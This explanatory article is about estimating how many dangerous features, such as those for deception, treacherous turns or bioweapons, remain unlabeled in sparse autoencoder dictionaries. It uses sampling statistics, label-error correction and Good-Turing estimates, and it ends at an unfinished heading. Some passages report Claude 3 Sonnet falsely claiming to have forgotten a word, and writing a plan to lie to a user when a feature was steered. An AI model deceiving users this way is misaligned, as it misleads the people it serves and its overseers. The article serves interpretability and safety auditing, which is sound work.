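# Estimating how many dangerous features remain among the unlabeled entries of a feature dictionary

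## What is a partly labeled dictionary, and what is there to count?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. They call the parts features and the full list a dictionary. A large dictionary has millions of entries, and only some have a reliable label, meaning a short description of what the feature responds to. A few of the labels written so far name things like deception or biological weapons. Estimating how many more such features are among the entries without a reliable label is a statistical problem, similar to inferring facts about a population from a survey sample or estimating how many species ecologists have not yet caught. The answer depends on what the entries are and which number one wants.

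### What the autoencoder takes in and gives out

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called its activations, which later layers use in their own computations. Researchers who tried to interpret these numbers one at a time often failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (one position in such a list) in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had studied in miniature networks. A network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions are nearly at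 right angles. The features then interfere with one another to some extent, but the interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

If that picture is right, the list of numbers *x* at one token is approximately a weighted sum of directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *f*₁ is how strongly that feature is active at this token, *b* is a constant offset, and *m* is the number of entries in the dictionary. Almost all the *f*'s are zero at any one token.

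The autoencoder takes *x* as input. Its first half, the encoder, computes each feature's *f* by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adding a constant and replacing a negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each *f* by its feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild *x*. Training adjusts both halves to keep the sum of two quantities small: the squared difference between *x* and the rebuilt version, and a penalty that grows with the sum of the *f*'s. Every active feature adds to this penalty, so training makes the autoencoder sparse.

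Many of the directions respond to something a person can name. This is an empirical finding, since nothing in the procedure refers to meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In the paper's largest dictionary, the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" was one for the bridge itself. The next most active were features for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases involving "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

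The researchers choose *m*, the length of the dictionary, before training starts, so it reflects their computing budget and is only weak evidence of how many features the model has. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, and that autoencoders and related methods only estimate them.

### Live and dead features

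Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 entries. They ran each finished dictionary over 10 million tokens and called a feature dead if it was never active. The other features are live. About 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features. The largest dictionary therefore has 32 times as many entries as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live features.

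On average, fewer than 300 of the 12 million live features were active on a given token, so the average live feature fired on less than one token in 40,000.

Whether a feature counts as live depends partly on how it is tested. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens of web text. When they split the text into passages of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never fired. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, the share fell to 5%. With 256-token passages from a different collection of text, closer to the training data, it was 1%.

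Rare features are the most likely to fail the test by chance. If tokens were independent draws, a feature that fires on one token in 100 million would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10 million, so it would usually be counted as dead. The text used for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries also included no conversations in the format people use with the model. Some of the 22 million "dead" entries may well fire on text that nobody tested.

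Other dead entries are a by-product of the training method. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a dictionary of about 16,000 entries for one layer of the model Qwen3-8B in which 77.4% were dead. Tripling its size raised the dead share to 89.4%, so the number of live features rose only from fewer than 4,000 to a little over 5,000. Changing how the autoencoder scores the match between an activation and a feature cut the smaller dictionary's dead share to 28.2%, leaving more than 11,000 live features. A dead share of 65% should therefore not be treated as a constant.

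More recent open dictionaries are also organized differently from the one for Claude 3 Sonnet. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) released a separate dictionary for every layer of seven Qwen models. Each dictionary has 32,000 to 128,000 entries and allows exactly 50 or 100 features to be active per token. The 27-billion-parameter model has 64 layers with about 80,000 entries each, or more than five million entries in total. A count of dangerous features always applies to one dictionary at one place in a model. Adding the counts for all 64 layers would probably count many of the same meanings repeatedly.

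### How a feature gets its label

People usually label a feature by collecting passages on which it fires and looking for what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues automated this. Their pipeline records where each feature fires in the 10 million tokens and picks 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. It then marks the active tokens and their strength, and uses a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) to write a description. A further step grades the description. In one version of this test, a scoring model uses the label to predict which passages in a mix activate the feature, so a label is considered good if it works as a classifier.

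Labeling cost about $200 per million features. At that rate, labeling all 12 million live features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $2,400. That is very little by the field's standards, so cost alone doesn't explain why a dictionary would be only partly labeled.

Labels made with little effort can be wrong in ways that matter when looking for dangerous features. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too narrow, while labels written from examples across the full range of activation strengths can be too vague to mean anything. They also describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. Templeton and colleagues could check that a feature's strong activations matched its label, but they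 had more difficulty measuring whether the feature activates reliably on text that fits the label. They also wrote that their dictionaries held "too many features to inspect exhaustively".

An entry should therefore count as labeled only if its label has passed some serious check. Unlabeled entries include those with no description and those with a machine-written guess that nobody has tested.

### Why anyone would want the count

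In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They thought the most promising tool would be the ability to list every feature in the model. A complete list would let researchers make claims about every feature, and it might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. This hope was later called enumerative safety. A partly labeled dictionary does not fulfil it, since a single unlabeled feature can make a claim about all of them false, but it might support an estimate of how many dangerous features remain.

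Elhage and colleagues qualify this aim in a footnote to the same paper. A model that has to represent the world will also represent bad behavior, so they suggested claiming that no deceptive-behavior feature takes part in certain circuits, the chains of computation that lead to an output, rather than that no such feature exists. This claim is weaker, but it still requires completeness because it covers all deceptive-behavior features, including any that nobody has found.

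*Critiques of Interpretability*, an online text on AI safety, raises a different objection, that risk often comes from high-level behaviors rather than individual features. That is a fair point about how useful a count would be, but the size of the count remains an open question.

The large laboratories have since moved away from the full program. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems of more direct use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made a similar shift, from decomposing models completely to safety work that should prove useful within 18 months. Anthropic still uses dictionaries, but according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model did something worrying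 and look at which features were active. This finds features worth knowing about but doesn't show how many the search has missed.

Some researchers doubt that a dictionary is the right list to read. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in current models have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use neurons directly to detect harmful text, and find them generally better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. If neurons replace dictionaries, people will still have a very long list of known length that they have read only in part, and the reasoning about random samples would change little.

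### What "dangerous" means

A feature is dangerous if its correct label would name a safety concern, such as deception or weapons. "Dangerous" describes only that label, not the model's behavior.

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for developing biological weapons, scam emails, backdoors in code, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The passages that activate them most are often tame. For treacherous turns, they include complaints about a company that changes its terms after an acquisition closes and about prosecutors who need not keep their word. For biding time, they include what reads like film dialogue about revenge. Templeton and colleagues point out that any model trained on a broad mix of human writing would be expected to have such features. They warn against reading much into the existence of these features, because knowing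 about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

The link between a feature's label and the model's behavior is weak in both directions. When the team forced a feature for secrecy or discreetness to five times its observed maximum, the model wrote a plan to lie to the user, so the feature has some causal connection to deceptive output. But the team also says that interesting results usually required pushing features beyond any value seen on ordinary text, and such experiments reveal little about what the model does without intervention.

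Counting is harder when a feature matters for safety but its label doesn't show it. When asked to "forget" a word, Claude 3 Sonnet would claim to have forgotten it, which is impossible for a model of its kind. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the false answer. Forcing that feature to twice its maximum led the model to reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. The feature was clearly relevant to an untruthful answer, but a count by label would leave it out because "internal conflicts and dilemmas" names no safety concern.

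The total also depends on whether the rule counts borderline labels, such as "secrecy or discreetness" or sarcastic praise, which Templeton and colleagues list under sycophancy. Two careful readers with different rules would get different totals from the same dictionary, so a count is meaningful only if the readers fix the rule before they start.

### Four different unknowns

Someone who asks how many dangerous features remain may have any of four quantities in mind.

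The simplest quantity to count is the number of dangerous features among the unlabeled entries of one particular dictionary. Under a fixed rule for what counts as dangerous, each live entry is either dangerous or not, even if no one has examined it, so the answer is a whole number between zero and the number of unlabeled live entries.

The number of distinct dangerous concepts among those entries is usually smaller than the number of dangerous features. A concept is a meaning a person could name, and one feature, several features, or none may track it. Larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. One San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponds to eleven in the largest. If a feature for deception splits the same way, eleven dangerous features may represent only one dangerous concept.

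The model also represents concepts that the dictionary lacks, and reading every entry would not reveal them. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist in the layer they studied, and wrote, "We don't have an estimate of how many features there are".

The last quantity is the rate at which undiscovered dangerous features fire on new text. A dictionary with more of these features can have a lower rate. Suppose one dictionary has 1,000 undiscovered dangerous features, each of which fires on one text in 10 million, and another has a single one, which fires on one text in 1,000. The features in the first dictionary together produce an average of one firing per 10,000 texts, a tenth of the rate in the second. The second dictionary is the more urgent problem for someone who monitors a model in use, but someone who wants to prove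 a statement about every feature has far more left to read in the first.

Methods from ecology answer only some of these questions, because a dictionary lists its entries. An ecologist who sets traps in a forest usually has to estimate how many species live there. Anyone with the dictionary file can count the entries, run the test for live features, and subtract the labeled ones to get the exact number that remain. Estimating how many of those are dangerous is like a health survey that estimates how many people on a complete population register have a disease. There is no such list of the concepts that the dictionary lacks, so their total has to be estimated too, as with the species in the forest.

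The table sets out what would play the part of a species, an individual animal and a sample in each case.

| Unknown | Species | Individual | Sample | What is known of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous features among the unlabeled entries | A dangerous feature | Its one entry in the dictionary | Entries drawn at random from the list | Number of entries known exactly; number of dangerous ones between zero and that |
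| Distinct dangerous concepts among those entries | A dangerous concept | Any entry that tracks the concept | Entries drawn at random from the list | Number of entries known; number of concepts unknown |
| Concepts the model represents but the dictionary lacks | A concept in the model | An occurrence of the concept in the model's activity | The text used to train the dictionary | Unknown, with no list to limit it |
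| How often unseen dangerous features fire | A dangerous feature | A text on which the feature fires | Texts run through the model | Not a total but a rate per text |

In the first row, every species has exactly one individual. A feature that fires on every page and a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens each occupy one line of the list, so a random draw from the list is equally likely to pick either. Sampling by text instead finds features in proportion to how often they fire, much as a trap mostly catches common animals, so it tends to miss the rare ones.

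Rare features are easy to draw from the list but can be hard to label. The pipeline of Paulo and colleagues calls for 40 passages per feature, and a feature active on fewer than one token in 250,000 will not appear in that many passages in a run of 10 million tokens. In the 131,000-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, about 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times in such a run. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates the description from the feature's direction in the model's activation space, which might in principle help when few passages are available. A trustworthy label would still require finding or writing text that activates the feature.

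## What does a random sample of labels prove about the rest?

A dictionary lists all its entries, so a team can label a random sample of them and estimate from it how many dangerous features are among the rest. This requires no theory of how features behave, but the sample must be truly random and the labels correct, and both are hard to achieve.

Suppose a dictionary has 12 million live features, about as many as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, and a team labels a random sample of 12,000, or one in a thousand. Suppose also that every label is correct, an assumption that the later calculations drop.

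### If none of the 12,000 is dangerous

Let *N* be the number of live features, *n* the number labeled, and *M* the unknown number of dangerous ones. If every set of *n* entries has the same chance of being the sample, the probability that it contains exactly *x* dangerous features is

P(*x*) = C(*M*, *x*) · C(*N* − *M*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items out of *a*. The denominator counts all possible samples, and the numerator counts those with *x* dangerous features and *n* − *x* harmless ones. This is the hypergeometric distribution, the usual model for counting special items in a sample drawn without replacement.

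The case *x* = 0 has a simple approximation. Each dangerous feature has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and all *M* of them escape with probability of about

P(0) ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*M*

In the invented example, the sample would miss every dangerous feature 90% of the time if there were 100 of them, 37% of the time if there were 1,000, and 5% of the time if there were 3,000. The 95% upper bound is the largest *M* for which the chance of finding none is at least 5%. Setting P(0) to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *M* · ln(1 − *n*/*N*) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and ln(1 − *n*/*N*) is about −*n*/*N* when the sample is a small part of the list, so *M* ≈ 3*N*/*n*.

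Statisticians call this the rule of three. If something did not happen in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3/*n*. Here that is 3/12,000, or one feature in 4,000, which allows about 3,000 dangerous features in the dictionary (2,993 by the exact formula). *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to about 4,600 features.

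The bound means that if *M* were any larger than 3,000, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no dangerous features. It does not mean that *M* has a 95% probability of being below 3,000. Veterinary epidemiologists reason in the same way when they argue that a country's cattle are free of an infection. They assume that the infection is present at some low rate and calculate how likely the tests would be to miss it (reviewed in Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). If a miss is unlikely enough, they reject the assumed rate. They cannot reject every rate above zero, because that would require a perfect test on every animal.

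Samples in interpretability research are usually far smaller than 12,000. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of autoencoders typically inspect around a hundred features by hand. If none of a hundred randomly chosen features were dangerous, the dictionary in the example could still contain about 350,000 dangerous features.

### If three of the 12,000 are dangerous

Now suppose that three of the 12,000 features turn out to be dangerous. The natural estimate scales up the share in the sample: 3/12,000 of 12 million is 3,000. (The same number came up as a bound when the sample contained none, but that is a coincidence.)

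For an exact interval, one tests every possible value of *M* and keeps those that the sample does not contradict. The upper end is the largest *M* for which three or fewer finds would have a probability of at least 2.5%, and the lower end is the smallest *M* for which three or more would. Since dangerous features are rare and the sample is a small part of the dictionary, the number of finds approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = *nM*/*N*. The two ends therefore solve

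e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 8.77

1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 0.62

Multiplying by *N*/*n* = 1,000 gives an interval of about 620 to 8,770. In *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes*, Bartroff, Lorden and Wang (2021) choose the cutoffs differently to make the intervals as short as possible on average while still covering the true *M* at least 95% of the time. Their method would not help much here, because the interval is wide mainly because the sample contained so few dangerous features. If the team labeled 1.2 million features and found 300 dangerous ones, the estimate would still be 3,000, but the interval would shrink to about 2,700 to 3,300.

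### How many labels it takes to exclude the last few

A bound of 3,000 does little to support a claim that no feature of a given kind exists. The table shows how the bound for the same invented dictionary falls as the team labels more features and still finds none of that kind.

| Share of live features labeled | Number labeled | 95% upper bound on dangerous features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 2,993 |
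| 1% | 120,000 | 298 |
| 10% | 1.2 million | 28 |
| 24% | 2.9 million | 10 |
| 50% | 6 million | 4 |
| 95% | 11.4 million | 0 |

At first, ten times as many labels reduce the bound to about a tenth. Lowering it to ten dangerous features requires labeling about 24% of the dictionary, and ruling out a single one requires 95%, since a sample of that size misses any given feature 5% of the time. The rule of three is too pessimistic for samples this large. With half the dictionary labeled, it gives a bound of six instead of four because it ignores how few unlabeled entries remain. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about crime. If 99% of a city's people report no burglary, that is much better evidence that there were none than the same report from 10%.

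Random sampling is good at ruling out large numbers of dangerous features but very bad at ruling out the last few, which enumerative safety would require.

### What counts as a random draw

The bound does not depend on how often features fire, because common and rare features have the same one-in-a-thousand chance of being sampled. But it covers only the list the team sampled from, which would exclude the 22 million dead entries in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

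Rare features can make a random sample less representative even after it is drawn. Suppose 30% of the 12,000 sampled features fire too seldom to label reliably, and the team drops them. The remaining 8,400 represent only the roughly 8.4 million features that someone could label. If none of the 8,400 is dangerous, the upper bound for that part of the dictionary is still about 3,000 dangerous features, but the sample gives no bound for the other 3.6 million. Replacing each dropped feature with one that is easier to label would make the sample look complete but still leave those 3.6 million without a bound.

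A sample that wasn't chosen at random gives no bound either. Templeton and colleagues picked the features for their detailed demonstrations because they had straightforward interpretations, and warn that these features do not represent the whole dictionary. A team that searches for deception will find a higher share of dangerous features than the dictionary has, and a team that labels whatever is easiest to describe may find a lower share. If a team labeled the 12,000 most active features and found nothing dangerous, it would have learned nothing about rarely active features, which had no chance of selection. Features can have different chances of selection, as when a survey samples some strata more heavily than others, but the team has to know those chances and none can be zero.

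### How a prior changes the answer

To state a probability that *M* is below 3,000, one needs a prior, which is a distribution describing what one believed about the share of dangerous features before seeing the labels. The beta distribution is a convenient choice. It has parameters *a* and *b* and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). If none of the *n* labeled features is dangerous, *b* becomes *b* + *n* and *a* stays the same.

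Under a uniform prior, with *a* = *b* = 1, every share of dangerous features from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If 12,000 sampled features are all harmless, the expected number of dangerous ones in the invented dictionary is about 1,000, and *M* is below about 3,000 with 95% probability. This limit matches the rule of three, but the prior is hard to defend because it implies an expected six million dangerous features before any have been read. With *a* = *b* = ½, another common default, the expected number falls to about 500 and the 95% limit to about 1,900.

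A prior based on evidence can move the estimate in the other direction. If an earlier random sample of 12,000 features from a similar dictionary contained three dangerous ones, the team might take *a* = 3 and *b* = 12,000. After finding no dangerous features in the new sample, it would expect about 1,500 dangerous features, with an upper limit of about 3,150.

The choice of prior thus changes the expected number threefold, but no reasonable prior makes zero the likely answer here. Templeton and colleagues had already found features for deception and biological weapons by searching for them, and those features would still exist even if a random sample contained no dangerous ones.

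### What wrong labels do to the count

Suppose now that labels are sometimes wrong. A labeler's sensitivity is the share of dangerous features that it marks as dangerous. Its specificity is the share of harmless features that it marks as harmless, and the rest are false alarms. If π is the true share of dangerous features, the share *p* that the labeler marks as dangerous is on average

*p* = Se · π + (1 − Sp) · (1 − π)

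where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Solving for π gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models that grade answers. They show that the uncorrected share *p* is too high on average when π is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and too low when it is above. For a labeler with 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the threshold is about 3%. Dangerous features are probably much rarer than that, so false alarms would outnumber misses and inflate the count.

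In the invented sample with three dangerous features, a labeler with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly mark about 120 safe features as dangerous. If it also catches all three real ones, it marks 123 features as dangerous, and only three of them are. A team that didn't correct for false alarms would estimate 123,000 dangerous features in the dictionary instead of 3,000.

In principle the correction removes the error, giving (0.01025 − 0.01)/0.99, or about 0.00025, which is 3,000 features, but this estimate is too imprecise to be much use. The number of false alarms varies by about 11 from sample to sample by chance, and each extra one adds about 1,000 features to the estimate. The team also has to measure the specificity by comparing the labeler with careful human judgments on a calibration set. If that set contains 1,000 harmless features, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues gives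 a standard error of roughly 40,000 features for the estimate of 3,000.

Small errors in the specificity matter just as much. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* warns that health officials who assume too low a specificity may wrongly declare a region free of this tapeworm infection, because they dismiss real cases as false alarms. For the invented dictionary, an error of a tenth of a percentage point moves the estimate by about 12,000 features. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model's specificity was 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, so the formula gave a negative estimate whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. The researchers set those estimates to zero. A labeler with that specificity would raise about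 380 false alarms in a sample of 12,000 features.

A much better remedy is to reread every feature the labeler marks. Meletis and colleagues explain that veterinary surveys of rare infections usually treat specificity as perfect because someone follows up every positive test. For the invented sample, this means carefully rereading 123 features, a small job compared with labeling 12,000. If the rereading is reliable, it removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed features as a problem.

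Misses are harder to correct than false alarms because nobody knows which features to reread. If the labeler's sensitivity is 70%, the chance of drawing and recognizing a given dangerous feature falls from 1 in 1,000 to 0.7 in 1,000. If the team finds no dangerous features in the sample, the upper bound rises from 3,000 to 3,000/0.7, or about 4,300. If it confirms three, the estimate is also about 4,300, with an interval of about 880 to 12,500.

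Even labeling every feature would not prove that none are dangerous, because the labeler can miss some. A labeler with 70% sensitivity would miss both of two dangerous features 9% of the time, so if it labeled the entire dictionary and found none, the 95% upper bound would still be two. This calculation assumes that the labeler misses features independently. If it cannot recognize some kind of deception, it will miss every feature of that kind, however many labels it writes.

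*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked conversations with customer-facing transaction agents for defects. It caught about a fifth of the defect patterns, and on one set of data it reported no defects. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate, but such a rate still gives a bound if the sensitivity is known. A labeler that recognizes 20% of dangerous features and finds none in 12,000 random features gives an upper bound of 15,000 dangerous features. But measuring sensitivity takes features already known to be dangerous. If a labeler recognizes 14 out of 20 such features, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 46% to 88%, and the bound could be anywhere from 3,400 to 6,600. The known features are also probably the easiest to recognize, so even that range may be too low.

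Lee and colleagues offer some help with the shortage. The calibration set may contain a much larger share of dangerous features than the dictionary does, as long as the labeler makes errors at the same rates on both. So a team can gather known examples wherever it finds them.

### How accurate automatic labels are

Published scores for automatic labels mostly measure whether a label predicts which passages activate a feature. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a typical design, although it scored the neurons of a specially built sparse model rather than autoencoder features. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the passages that most strongly activated that neuron. It then used only the description to sort 20 other passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. It sorted 86.6% correctly, compared with 56.5% for the neurons of a minimal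 dense model and 50% for guessing.

A label can be much too broad and still get a score like this, because half of the test passages activate the feature, while almost no ordinary passages do. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in 1,000 and the scoring model is right 86.6% of the time on both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, it would flag about 87 of the 100 active ones and more than 13,000 inactive ones. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a label as a hypothesis that needs testing on hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the active ones but lack the property the label names. For a label like "biological weapons", these could be passages about vaccines or ordinary epidemics.

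More worryingly, labels can get similar scores on trained models and on models that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. They drew 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and run the tests that scored them. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across layers. Scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced each word's input to the model with new random noise every time the word appeared. The trained version had a clearer advantage in smaller models.

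This is probably because text has structure before any model processes it. Many features of the randomized models respond to a single word or word fragment, which is easy to describe and predict. In later layers, features of the trained models respond to a wider range of words, and some of these features still have accurate labels. Heap and colleagues accordingly claim only that average label scores are not enough to show that autoencoders find something real in trained models. A randomized model could easily have a feature that fires on the word "weapon". That feature would get a correct label and be counted as dangerous, although the model had learned nothing about weapons.

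Some of the labels in the paper's examples are also plainly wrong. One feature of a randomized model fires on the letters "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its automatic label describes nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. A reader looking for features about power-seeking might well pick out this one because of its label.

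Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring how often labels fail. They studied all 16,384 features of a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, each with descriptions from three language models. Three interpretability experts used purpose-built software to make between 138 and 168 judgments each in about two hours, and a classifier extended these to the other features. By this method, 45% to 51% of the features had adequate descriptions. Another 43% to 46% were noisy, meaning that they fired on passages with no coherent pattern, and 5% to 9% had a pattern that the descriptions missed. The remaining few dozen were failures in which two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary.

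A noisy feature has no correct label, so it cannot be dangerous, but it can cause a false alarm if a language model describes a pattern in it anyway. Kim and colleagues found that a rule based only on automatic scores approved 58% of the noisy features in a reference set of 233. Features whose pattern the descriptions missed reduce sensitivity. They made up between 9% and 16% of all features with either an adequate description or a missed pattern, so if dangerous features were typical, a labeler would recognize most of them.

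These percentages are rough because the experts did not judge a random sample. The software first showed them typical features, then the ones its classifier found most ambiguous. On the reference set, the experts' judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect (macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight), but the labels the classifier extrapolated from their judgments scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues note that difficult features are overrepresented in the reference set, so the classifier probably does better on the rest, but nobody knows by how much. One of the experts suggested that the software also show a random sample of the automatic judgments for checking, which would have measured the classifier's accuracy on the rest.

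A label can also be correct but too general to reveal a danger. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalyzed 722 features from two small models that experts had labeled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Some repetition was inevitable because the features came from many layers of both models, and repeated labels do not by themselves distort a count of features. But the labels averaged three words, and of the 70 notes that experts added, 39 qualified the label with words such as "mostly" or "except". A feature for hidden intentions in negotiations could get the label "business negotiations", which would be true and pass the usual tests.

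None of these studies measured sensitivity and specificity for dangerous features, which the correction needs. Some evidence suggests that sensitivity would also vary within a dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. Stable features, which reappeared in almost every run, scored better on automatic labeling than unstable ones, which reappeared in almost none, and were 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect score. Unstable features also fired less than half as often on average, and 38.9% of their labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features. If rarely firing dangerous features also get worse labels, a sensitivity measured on common ones will be too high for the whole dictionary, and the corrected 95% bound will be too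 low.

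## How likely is the next text to turn up a new dangerous feature?

A random sample of dictionary entries doesn't account for how often each feature fires. Someone monitoring a model in use mainly needs to know how often new text will activate a dangerous feature that no reviewer has seen. Finding this out requires a sample of texts instead of entries, and a way to estimate how often features absent from that sample will fire.

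### A catch of 40 dangerous features

Suppose reviewers run 100,000 texts through a model, examine the five most active features on each, and find 40 distinct dangerous features, some of them many times.

| Texts in which a feature appeared | Number of dangerous features | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 7, 9, 12, 15, 20, 31, 44 and 90 | 8 (one each) | 228 |
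| Total | 40 | 286 |

A feature found in exactly one text is a singleton, and one found in exactly two is a doubleton. In this example, a feature "fires" on a text only if it is among the five that the reviewers read. They would miss a dangerous feature that always ranks sixth or lower, and the estimates below would not cover it. We also assume that the reviewers label every feature correctly.

We want to estimate the missing mass, which is the expected number of unseen dangerous features that fire on the next text. If feature *j* fires on a share *p*ⱼ of texts, the missing mass is the sum of *p*ⱼ over the dangerous features that reviewers have not yet seen. We can't estimate it from how often those features fired in the sample, because that count is always zero.

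### Leaving out one text at a time

We can treat each text in the sample as if it were new. We set aside one of the 100,000 texts and check whether it contains a dangerous feature that none of the other 99,999 contain. Then we put it back and repeat this with the next text.

A feature that appeared in two or more texts never counts as new, because at least one of its texts is always still in the sample. A singleton counts as new exactly once, when its only text is the one left out. So the 100,000 trials produce 20 discoveries, one for each singleton. If *K*₁ is the number of singletons and *n* the number of texts,

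missing mass ≈ *K*₁/*n* = 20/100,000 = 0.0002

or one firing of an unseen dangerous feature per 5,000 texts. This is the Good–Turing estimator. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, describes it as leave-one-out cross-validation, the common practice of testing a predictor on a data point withheld from its training.

The estimator does not require knowing how often each feature fires. If a feature fires on a share *p* of texts, the probability that it is absent from a sample of *n* texts and then fires on the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that it is a singleton is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), and dividing this by *n* gives almost the same expression, with one fewer factor of (1 − *p*). For example, a feature that fires on one text in a million has a 90% chance of not firing on any of the 100,000 texts and a 9% chance of being a singleton, so on average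 it contributes about 0.9 in a million to both the missing mass and the estimate. The two contributions nearly match at every frequency, so their sums over all features also nearly match, however many features there are.

One can also leave out one meeting at a time instead of one text. Of the 286 meetings, 20 were with a singleton, so about 7% of future meetings with a dangerous feature would be with a new one, and the rest would be with the 40 known features.

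That sounds like good coverage, but exposure depends on volume. Over a billion similar texts, a missing mass of 0.0002 means about 200,000 firings of dangerous features that the reviewers never saw. (Whether the texts a model meets in use are similar enough to the sample is a separate problem.)

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published it in 1953, as Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, recount. Its general form gives the probability that the next meeting is with some feature already met exactly *l* times:

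(*l* + 1) · *K*ₗ₊₁ / (number of meetings)

where *K*ₗ₊₁ is the number of features met *l* + 1 times. With *l* = 0 this is the 7% above. With *l* = 1 it is 2 × 5/286, or 3.5%, so the 20 singletons together should supply only half as many future meetings as they did in the sample. They were partly lucky finds, and on average each probably fires on about one text in 200,000.

The formula becomes unreliable for common features. One feature in the invented catch appeared in seven texts and none appeared in eight, so the formula wrongly gives that feature a probability of zero. Good fixed this by smoothing the counts before applying the formula. The estimate of the missing mass uses only the number of singletons, which is usually large enough not to need smoothing.

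### When one text activates several features

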